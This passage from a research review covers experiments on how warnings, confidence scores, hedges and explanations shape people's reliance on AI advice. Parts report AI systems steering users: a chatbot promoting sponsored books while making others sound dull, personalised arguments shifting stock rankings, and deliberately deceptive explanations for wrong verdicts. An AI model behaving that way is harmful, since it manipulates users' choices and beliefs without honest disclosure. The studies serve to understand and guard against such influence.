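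The labels may have marked the wrong part of the conversation. The chatbot praised sponsored books, but it also added caveats to the others or described them flatly. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot played down the others more, though this is only a correlation. A reader who discounts the praise for a labelled book still has no reason to find the other books more appealing, because the labels don't show that the chatbot deliberately made them sound dull.

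After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between versions. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each version where the chatbot tried to persuade people, compared with 1.2 percentage points for the search page.

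A fall of 5 points from about 35% is small in absolute terms, but it means that about one in seven of the people who had kept their book changed their mind. People whose book was not sponsored had little reason to switch. If only people with sponsored books switched, and if people had kept sponsored and other books at the same rate, then about one in four of those who had kept a sponsored book switched in the group with the openly persuading chatbot. Telling people afterwards therefore changed what some of them did, but most stood by a choice that the chatbot had steered.

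The fall was just as large among people who had already seen labels identifying the sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments. Unlike the labels, the debriefing presented the experiment as a study of manipulation. Some people may also have given up their book because they resented the researchers for misleading them.

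### Influence that people do not notice

The scores for identifying promoted books were low mainly because few people reported any bias. Only 22.3% of those who talked with the unlabelled persuading chatbot did. The researchers gave a score of zero to anyone who reported no bias. This makes the 35.1% in the labelled version hard to interpret, because someone who had read that the chatbot would promote certain books might not describe open promotion as bias.

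The writing experiments are clearer evidence of unnoticed influence. Most users of the biased assistant thought it was reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking. The third-person effect would predict this.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, compared what influenced people's product ratings with what they said had helped them. For each of four Amazon products, 278 participants read an AI summary and a set of customer reviews, one after the other, and rated the product before and after each. The AI summary shifted their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but participants ranked it as more helpful in only 15.6%. The ranking matched the more influential source in about two-thirds of cases. In most of the mismatches, participants ranked the reviews as more helpful although the summary had shifted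 their ratings more.

Wang and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance. The gap also has a less troubling explanation. A shopper might read a negative summary first, lower her rating, and then find four reviews that confirm the summary. The reviews don't change her rating, so the whole shift counts as the summary's influence. She could still reasonably call the reviews more helpful, because they gave her grounds to believe the summary. Consistent with this explanation, AI summaries had much more influence when they came first.

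People can also notice an influence and yield to it anyway. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three drug company stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and then rank them again. In half the conversations, the AI tailored its arguments to the participant's values and circumstances. This tailoring raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, although the recommendation and the evidence were the same in both groups.

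Personalisation moved participants' stock rankings towards the AI's, even though they noticed it and said they felt more influenced. Their ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness and other qualities did not detectably change, but with 120 people on each side of the comparison, the study could easily have missed a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation. The shift in rankings was not necessarily harmful, because the researchers had chosen stocks that people could defensibly rank in any order. Still, the result is a problem for any safeguard that works by making people aware of influence.

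### Doubts about real videos

A warning can also fail by making people doubt what is true. In the second bribery experiment, some participants read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. The reminder did not significantly change whether they thought the video was fake. But it lowered the average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49 among people who watched a real recording of an actor performing the confession.

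The same reminder lowered the rating for the deepfake from 2.14 to 0.73. The larger fall might mean that the reminder helped people tell the two videos apart, as well as making them more sceptical in general. But the experiment had only about 40 people in each group, too few to establish that. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general deepfake warnings.

Knowing that a fake is present does not help people much in finding it. Lewis et al. (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, warned people that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% selected the deepfake and nothing else, while the rest selected at least one genuine video. Picking one video at random would have been right 20% of the time.

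A specific warning spares viewers this search, but only if whoever issues it can identify fakes reliably. Clark and Lewandowsky also put their specific warning on the real bribery video, and the share of viewers who judged Carter guilty because of what they saw fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. An official who really had taken a bribe could therefore gain a good deal by persuading a platform to label the footage as fake.

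## Experiments on uncertainty statements and error warnings

Error warnings apply to all of an AI system's answers, while uncertainty statements apply to particular ones. Researchers have tested both by giving people AI advice that is sometimes wrong and recording when they follow it.

### Notices that the AI can make mistakes

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. One group also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students who saw the notice changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

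The title overstates the trial's evidence. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. From a starting rate of 15.3%, that means a rate between about 8% and about 32%, so the notice could have halved the rate or doubled it. Kiyak and colleagues suggest that the students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that a warning could hardly reduce it. On a scale from 0 (ignoring advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), the students scored 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice.

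The researchers also wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so following ChatGPT was not clearly a mistake. The trial could show whether the notice made students more reluctant to take advice, but not whether it helped them reject bad advice.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found a warning that may have done so. They asked 400 Americans to answer two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from the model GPT-4o, and answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the AI might not have all the information about the user's situation. Another group saw the words with the highest model uncertainty highlighted. A third group read an argument for an answer, but the advice never stated that answer.

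The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The last column gives d′, a measure of discrimination, calculated from these rates.

| Form of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
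| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

People who saw the reminder followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, which is the goal of a safeguard. Highlighting mostly made people follow less of both.

The evidence for the reminder is thin, though. Bo and colleagues measured discrimination by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, and the improvement in this ratio had a p-value of 0.04. A result at least that strong turns up by chance about once in 25 comparisons, and they made twelve without correcting for the number. None of the three designs significantly improved the ratio for the jars.

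If the reminder did work, one reason could be that these participants followed more than half of the wrong advice when it came without a warning, so they had more room to improve than the medical students. Another could be that they were able to act on the reminder. Someone can check a logic argument by rereading the question but cannot count beans hidden inside a jar, and the researchers had asked participants not to use outside sources.

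Both experiments recorded whether people followed the advice, but not what they did before deciding. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed this research and separated three steps that studies often merge. A user may become sceptical of an answer, try to verify it (with or without success), and then rely on it or not. All 18 studies in their main table examined reliance, six examined verification and only two examined scepticism.

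In the medical trial, students who ignored the notice may already have been sceptical, or they may have become sceptical but had no way to check. A better notice would not help the first group, but a link to a reference work might help the second. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the cues they reviewed, although such warnings are among the easiest for an organisation to add.

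### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot can also express uncertainty in the answer itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. Participants could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers. The AI answered four of the eight questions correctly.

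In one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". In another, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems...". People who never saw a hedge agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time. Agreement was significantly lower in the first-person group, at 74.8%, but not in the impersonal group, at 77.6%. Accuracy rose from 63.9% without hedges to 72.8% with first-person ones. People who had no AI scored 74.2%.

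Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The phrase therefore carried no real information about the answer, and worked like an error warning that appeared half the time. A follow-up analysis shows how often people gave the correct answer in each situation:

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
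| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

In both groups, hedges led people to give fewer correct answers when the AI was right and more when it was wrong, and the gain was larger than the loss. Because this AI was wrong half the time, hedges increased correct answers overall. If the rates in the table stayed the same, an impersonal hedge placed at random would reduce correct answers overall once the AI was right on more than about 57% of questions. For the first-person hedge, the threshold is about 74%. These estimates are rough, but they show why a result from an AI that is right half the time may not hold for one that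 is right nine times out of ten.

The first-person group also did better when the AI was wrong and did not hedge. They answered 43.6% of these questions correctly, compared with 33.0% for people whose AI never hedged. Seeing hedges on some answers may have made them more careful with the rest. With only about 100 people in each group, chance could also explain part of the gap.

This experiment doesn't establish that first-person wording works better, although researchers often cite it as evidence for that. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. On individual answers, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect, lowering agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. The first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant. The only clear difference between the wordings was that people were less willing to use the system again after first-person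 hedges, which gives a company that cares about repeat customers a reason to avoid that wording.

Real conversations weakly support the idea that hedging prompts people to check. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 AI answers together with the user's next message, most of them from conversations with ChatGPT and similar chatbots. In about 369,000 of these exchanges, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of those. Hedged answers drew more of both reactions, and a slightly larger share of the reactions were questions such as "Are you sure?" rather than flat disagreement.

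The records do not show whether the answer was right, or whether the user opened a link or searched elsewhere. A chatbot may also hedge most on difficult questions, where people would question the answer anyway. The association is too small and too indirect to show that hedging protects anyone.

### Calibrated and miscalibrated confidence

A confidence score is more precise than a hedge, and it can be wrong in more than one way. An AI is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence in 50 of the answers and 50% in the other 50, and gets 70 right in total. The table shows two ways this could happen.

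| | Right among those marked "90%" | Right among those marked "50%" | Average stated confidence | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70% | 70% |
| Matched only on average | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 70% |

Suppose a user is right on 60% of questions alone, whatever score the AI gives. If they accept the answers marked "90%" and work out the others themselves, they get 75 right with the first AI (45 + 30) and 65 with the second (35 + 30). Accepting every answer would give them 70 with either AI, so using the scores gains them five correct answers with the first and loses them five with the second, even though both AIs are equally accurate and equally confident on average. An AI that marked every answer "70%" would also be calibrated, but its scores would not help the user choose which answers to check.

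In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to AI advice with fitting or misleading confidence labels. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. Each piece of advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label fitted the advice, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven it was misleading, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one, and on five it was medium. After participants saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with fitting labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones.

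Misleading confidence labels did the most damage by making people reject correct advice. When people started with the right answer and the AI confidently recommended a wrong one, they kept their own answer more often than not. But when people started with a wrong answer and the AI recommended the right one with low confidence, most kept their wrong answer. An AI that understates its confidence may therefore do more harm than it seems to.

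We can't infer from the 20-point gain how much ordinary calibrated scores would help. In the example above, a calibrated AI is right on half of the answers it marks "50%", but Fregosi and colleagues would count a right answer with low confidence as miscalibrated. Their fitting labels were closer to an answer key than to any score a real system could produce. The experiment also had no unlabelled advice for comparison, and it used the two kinds of label on different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles. It does show that people follow confidence labels closely enough that label quality matters a great deal.

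### Telling people that the scores are wrong

A company could also disclose that its AI's scores are unreliable. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw an AI's answer with a percentage score and could change their own answer. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs in every group, but its average score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

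In the first experiment, nobody explained the scores, and only 26% of the group with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. This group followed wrong advice more often than the group with matching scores. Their accuracy improved by 7.2 points with the AI's help, compared with 11.9 points for the group with matching scores. People with the underconfident AI rejected more of its correct advice and improved by 6.5 points.

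In the second experiment, participants read a statement that their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, with an example in numbers. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and confirm that they understood the statement. After each of ten practice photographs, they learned whether they had been right, and they also learned how accurate they and the AI had been overall. About three-quarters of those whose AI was overconfident or underconfident now recognised the problem.

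| Overconfident AI | No explanation | Explanation and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that it was overconfident | 26% | 74% |
| Misuse (following wrong advice) | 41.3% | 31.6% |
| Disuse (rejecting right advice) | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| Improvement in accuracy with the AI's help | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The disclosure changed both beliefs and behaviour, but accuracy changed only slightly, and not significantly. People used the information to discount the AI in general when they only needed to correct its scores. An AI whose average score is 80% but who is right on 70% of photographs is still slightly more accurate than people working alone, who were right on 65%.

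The mistake is clearer with the underconfident AI. Participants who learned that it was right more often than its confidence scores suggested trusted its predictions less than the first group had, and rejected about as much of its correct advice as before. The information should have made them more willing to follow its advice. They seem to have treated any fault in the scores as a fault in the answers.

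Li and colleagues' results are some of the most direct evidence that people can understand a true statement about an AI system, act on it, and be no better off. But the researchers ran the versions with and without the explanation as separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to receive it. The explanation also came with feedback, and either could have caused the distrust. Still, the feedback should have helped people see that the AI was right more often than not.

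"Well calibrated" meant only that the AI's average score matched its overall accuracy, like the second AI in the example above. Scores that also pick out the doubtful answers could have a larger benefit than the difference between 7 and 12 points.

### Marking doubtful words and steps

A long answer can contain one doubtful claim among ten sound ones, and a single score for the whole answer does not show which claim is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested ways to show uncertainty about parts of an answer with 192 American graduates who had no medical job. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a model that was right on four. One group saw plain answers, and another saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, each with its own score. The fourth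 saw a shade of red behind each word that showed the model's uncertainty about it.

| | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marking | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Steps marked | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Words marked | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change | 64.8% |

Marking individual words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more often. They accepted 88.6% of its right answers and 57.3% of its wrong ones, compared with 82.7% and 51.7% without the marks. People seem to have become more accepting in general, with little change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

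One possible explanation is that the shading made the unshaded words look as if someone had checked them. The shading was also based on the probability that the model would produce each word, which isn't what most readers would assume it measured. A correct word such as "doctor" can have a low probability because "physician" would also be correct, while a false dose can have a high one. Bo and colleagues used the same kind of measure for their highlighting, which lowered people's opinion of the advice without making them significantly better at judging it.

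The diagram of steps, which was meant to expose doubt, left agreement unchanged but led people to check outside sources less. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised all the key information. Some of the skipped checks may not have mattered, because people in this group searched the web for 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong but only 15.7% of those it got right. They were also less confident in their own answers than people who saw no marking.

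The bar for the whole answer did not help either. The group that saw it had an accuracy of 61.7%, and none of the differences in accuracy was significant. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates, because they wanted to reproduce what current methods provide. The results therefore apply more to imperfect markings than to accurate ones. Each level of detail also had its own design, so the diagram may have reduced checking because of its format rather than its level of detail.

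### An AI that sometimes declines to answer

The strongest way for an AI to express doubt is to give no answer. If all mistakes are equally bad, it should decline to answer whenever it is less likely than the user to be right. Declining questions it would get wrong also makes its remaining answers more reliable, so users should be readier to accept them. For example, if an AI would get 80 of 100 questions right and declines ten of the 20 it would get wrong, it is right on 80 of the 90 it answers, or 89%.

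*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to an AI that sometimes withholds advice. In the experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group had an AI that advised on every decision. The other group read that their AI would give advice when it judged that its input would help, and on two of the middle decisions it displayed only "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

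The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the 30% who rated themselves highest, 53.3% switched with the selective AI and 38.2% with the one that always advised. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that was not significant on its own. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded.

The selective AI seems to have prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted corrections to their wrong answers. Before it first withheld advice, acceptance rates were similar in both groups. Afterwards, acceptance fell to 41.4% in the group that always received advice, compared with 67.2% in the group with the selective AI. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of weighing one recommendation after another, and self-rated experts with the selective AI did report less mental effort. But in the researchers'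 own analysis, reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance with the selective AI, so most of that increase remains unexplained.

The experiment leaves out the most important test of a safeguard, because the AI's advice was always sound and nobody could over-rely on it. The researchers also chose at random when the AI would stay silent, contrary to what participants had read, so they couldn't tell from its silence which answers were doubtful. The result shows that withholding some advice can make confident people more receptive to the rest, which could hurt them if that advice were sometimes wrong.

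### Features that go with better decisions

The case is strongest for statements that reliably separate an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In Fregosi and colleagues' puzzles, people followed the labels and did much better when the labels were accurate. A statement about a particular answer has no advantage if it is unreliable. On the logic questions, a plain reminder at the end of the advice worked at least as well as highlighting individual words, because the highlighting was a poor guide to error. No experiment here directly compared a general warning with an accurate statement about each answer, so the case for preferring the accurate statement rests partly on the arithmetic in the earlier worked example.

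Short descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail may be a useful middle course between general warnings and uncertainty statements about each answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe work by Cabrera and colleagues in which reading such descriptions improved people's error detection and use of advice in three different tasks. The system doesn't have to estimate its uncertainty about each answer, and users learn where to look for errors, which they don't learn from "AI can make mistakes".

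Ease of checking also seems to matter, though the evidence is less direct. Blanchard and colleagues report that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies, probably because these made checking easier. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people without the AI reported searching the internet for 92.9% of questions, compared with 19.1% for people whose AI never hedged. The second group could have searched just as easily, but they already had an answer. Real chatbots often make checking harder than it needs to be. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the answers they studied appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained a web address.

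First-person wording has the weakest support of these features, because the evidence for it comes from one experiment in which the two wordings did not differ significantly on any measure of good decisions.

These results come from short sessions with few questions. Bo and colleagues used two logic questions, Kiyak and colleagues used three cases, and the other two medical experiments used eight questions each. No participant saw the same warning over several weeks, and Bo and colleagues expect users to start ignoring a fixed reminder. The larger problem is that the AI was right only about half the time in most of these experiments, which makes extra caution look more useful than it would be with a more accurate system.

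Consider an AI that is right on 95 of 100 questions, with a cue that flags half of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. The cue would flag about seven answers, two-thirds of them false alarms. A user who replaced every flagged answer with their own, and was right 60% of the time, would correct 1.5 errors on average and introduce 1.9 new ones. The same cue would help a user who looked up the flagged answers in a reliable source. As AI systems become more accurate, the value of an uncertainty statement therefore depends less on whether it makes people doubt an answer and more on whether they can check that answer.

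## Experiments on explanations given to people who judge AI output

Unlike a warning or a confidence score, an explanation gives people something to examine, but how much this helps depends on what the explanation contains. Suppose an AI system states that 8,633 is not a prime number. It could add that the number has factors other than 1 and itself, which only repeats what "not prime" means. It could add a paragraph of number theory that most readers can neither follow nor fault. Or it could add that 8,633 is 89 × 97, which anyone can confirm with one multiplication. All three sound better than the answer alone, but only the last lets an ordinary reader check the answer.

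Even an explanation that is easy to follow can mislead, because a fluent system can write a good one for a wrong answer. A convincing explanation is evidence for an answer only if right answers get convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. In terms of odds,

odds of being right, given a convincing explanation = odds beforehand × (R ÷ W),

where R is the share of right answers that come with a convincing explanation and W is the share of wrong answers that do. If an AI is right 80% of the time, the odds beforehand are 4 to 1. With R at 90% and W at 30%, they rise to 12 to 1, a 92% chance of being right. With W at 85%, they rise only to about 4.2 to 1, or 81%. In that case the explanation should hardly change a user's mind. If it does, it has persuaded without informing.

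### Reasons without content

Psychologists call a reason that adds no information "placebic". An example is asking to go first at a photocopier "because I have to make copies". Langer, Blank and Chanowitz introduced the idea in 1978. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that Langer's team found people would accept an uninformative excuse if the inconvenience was small, and proposed that people think carefully about a reason only when something prompts them to.

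Eiband and colleagues reported a similar effect with AI in a small 2019 study. Users of a prototype app that recommended healthy food trusted it more when it explained its recommendations, and empty explanations raised their trust as much as real ones. Other results are mixed. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Pias and colleagues in which empty explanations made people agree with an AI classifier much more often, and one by Bingjie Liu in which such explanations increased trust only when people thought they came from a human.

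The same team ran two experiments of its own, each comparing no explanation, a placebic explanation and an "actionable" one, which gives people information they can use in later cases. The first, described in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), taught online workers two chess tactics. When a participant made a wrong move in a practice puzzle, an assistant recommended the right one. For one puzzle, the placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous" and the actionable one was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", meaning that the pawn attacks both pieces at once. Participants then solved more puzzles without help.

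In the second experiment, 189 US residents chose the ages at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. The placebic explanations only restated that the recommended age would pay the most. The actionable explanations gave the rule behind the recommendation, for instance that someone with a long life ahead should claim late because the monthly payments will be larger.

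| Test without help | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Average error in pension age (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both tests, people did significantly better after actionable explanations than after placebic ones. The advantage over no explanation is less certain. It was not significant in chess, and in the pension test it was significant for the bonus people earned but not for their average error. Placebic explanations were equivalent to no explanation, to within half a year of error.

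Participants' opinions barely reflected these differences. In the pension experiment, satisfaction with the assistant was the same to within half a point on a seven-point scale after both kinds of explanation. Placebic explanations did not leave people significantly more satisfied than no explanation in either experiment. This seems to conflict with the food app result, although Eiband and colleagues asked about trust, not satisfaction.

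The assistant's recommendations were always right, so nobody had to spot a mistake. People learned a rule they could apply themselves, which is useful for judging an AI's answers later, but neither experiment tested how well people judge such answers.

### The cost of checking

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendations, whether or not the AI was right (cited in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*). The fuller display in the car-price experiment had the same effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues replied in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make the AI's answer easy enough to check. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) discuss this account alongside Fok and Weld's argument that explanations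 help only when users can verify the answer.

A little arithmetic shows how the account works. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, L the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and k the cost of a check that would catch the error. Checking pays when pL is greater than k. Without an explanation, the only available check may be to do the whole task oneself, at a cost of t. An explanation therefore makes checking worthwhile only when

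k < pL < t.

Someone testing 8,633 without knowing its factors would have to try 24 prime numbers to find one that divides it. At ten seconds each, that takes four minutes, whereas multiplying the factors, 89 and 97, takes ten seconds. If the AI is wrong one time in ten and a wrong answer wastes ten minutes of the user's time, the expected loss is one minute, which justifies the multiplication but not the four minutes of division. If the AI is wrong one time in a hundred, the expected loss falls to six seconds, and even the multiplication isn't worth doing.

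On this account, people who accept a wrong answer with a long explanation aren't necessarily careless. They may have correctly judged that working through the explanation would take more effort than it was worth. Placebic explanations fail because they don't make the answer any easier to check. Some right answers also have no explanation that is easy to check. For example, no single multiplication can show that a number is prime.

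### Arguments for right and wrong answers

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) measured how much an explanation adds to the effect of a wrong verdict. The 1,192 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw a verdict from GPT-3, a model from 2020, with or without an explanation, and could change their rating. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by a further 0.72.

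Explanations for false headlines were 0.35 points less persuasive when they did not logically support the verdict. People were therefore responding to more than the presence of a reason, contrary to what the theory of placebic information might suggest. But people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation. The comparison with honest AI in the paper's title is less secure, because Danry and colleagues measured how far people's beliefs moved, and anyone who already leaned towards the truth had less room to move when the AI was honest.

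Those explanations were deceptive by design, whereas Palod and colleagues tested the kinds that users of current systems see, on problems that few of the participants could solve. They gave 125 high school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems each from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. An AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants decided whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct decision. Accepting every answer would be right half the time, so even a perfect check added only 12.5 cents per problem on average, a small reward for working through a difficult problem.

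Researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. In the table, d′ measures discrimination and is calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
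|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

A second set of figures in the paper implies slightly different acceptance rates for wrong answers. Half the answers were wrong, so the share of wrong answers accepted is 1 + H − 2A, where H is the share of right answers accepted and A is the share of all decisions that were correct. For the reasoning trace, this is 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604, or about 55%. The same formula gives 53% for the answer alone, 52% for the summary, 58% for the one-sided argument and 47% for the two-sided one. Depending on which set of figures is used, traces either left the acceptance of wrong answers unchanged or raised it by about 2 points.

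Traces mainly raised the acceptance of right answers, by almost 15 points. People who saw traces and people who saw two-sided arguments made equally accurate decisions (60.4%) and had almost the same d′. Two-sided arguments made people more reluctant to accept answers in general, which is an advantage if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. The abstract's claims go beyond these results: that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness", and that only two-sided arguments improve people's ability to tell right from wrong.

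Even these conclusions are uncertain, because each percentage is based on about 100 decisions. If the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the effect of two-sided arguments on wrong answers would run from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 7. The interval for the effect of traces on right answers would run from about 2 to 28 points. Each person made several decisions, so the true intervals are probably wider. The paper's main text reports no significance tests.

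Participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 56.5% of the traces helpful, compared with 83% of the one-sided arguments, even though a different model had written the arguments after the fact. People accepted 86.7% of answers when the trace seemed helpful and 35.6% when it did not. The paper's figures imply that about 55% of the answers with helpful-seeming traces were right, compared with about 44% of the others. Following such a weak clue made sense in an experiment that paid for each correct decision, but an engineer would want much better than a 55% chance of being right before building something.

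Two-sided arguments also have a limitation. The model writes a case against every answer, so readers learn nothing from the fact that one exists and have to compare the strength of the two sides. In the example Palod and colleagues publish, the AI's answer was right, and the case against it listed mistakes that someone could have made, such as getting the sign of one integral wrong. Readers at least learn from such a list which step to redo, if they know how.

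### Finding a flaw in the reasoning

People can find mistakes in an AI's reasoning when the steps are short and they know a mistake may be there. Lim and colleagues took correct GPT-5 solutions, each about four steps long, to arithmetic, factual and logic problems and inserted one mistake into some of them. Fifty adults recruited in university classes looked for mistakes in solutions presented in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, they located the mistake 95.5% of the time and raised a false alarm on 7.7% of the correct solutions. When the solutions stated a plan before carrying it out, participants located only 57.1% of the mistakes and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct solutions.

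Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that serve them worse. The evidence for the preference is weak, because 13 people liked the planned format best and 11 chose the plain one. Each participant also judged only one problem in each format, so a format's false-alarm rate depends on a few dozen decisions at most. The difference between formats in how well people found mistakes is large enough to take more seriously. Headings and plans make a solution look orderly, and a reader may take in the structure without checking the steps. In the medical experiment described earlier, marking uncertainty on each step did not make people check more either.

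*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also gave people flawed chains of reasoning, and found that the more they agreed with the model and trusted it, the fewer flaws they detected. Trust may have made them less attentive, or they may have trusted the model because they hadn't noticed the flaws. Participants were poor at noticing missing steps, possibly because readers fill in obvious steps themselves.

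### What people look at and what wins their trust

Eye tracking can show whether an explanation draws attention away from the evidence. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, had 16 nurses and ward managers review an AI system's suggested changes to a shift plan. The participants saw six suggestions with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. The median share of viewing time spent on the plan itself was 71.2% without explanations and 63.5% with them. Participants accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions either way, and most said the explanations were useful.

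Rollwagen and colleagues infer that the explanations replaced checking, which is plausible because a bad suggestion would show up in the plan. However, explanations add text to read, so the plan's share of viewing time was bound to fall somewhat. The average time spent on the plan dropped from 124 to 104 seconds, but people varied so much that the drop could be due to chance. The study also did not score whether accepting each suggestion was the right decision, so spending less time on the plan may have done no harm.

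Experts can also respond to the wrong features of an explanation. In a tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players worked in teams with AI systems. On some questions, each team gave its own answer, saw answers and explanations from two AI systems, and then settled on a final answer. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each one, on its own, predicted whether the AI was right and whether the players chose its answer.

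The best guides to correctness were signs that the AI had understood the question (76% accurate) and that its reasoning was coherent (72%). The players' choices depended more on whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) and on superficial similarity in meaning (66%) or wording (63%). The only feature in the top six for both correctness and players' choices was whether the explanation rested on evidence in the question. In one match, one AI supported a team's answer with 95% confidence, but the team switched to the other AI's answer, which had 80% confidence. The second AI's explanation had cited the question's own words, and its answer was correct.

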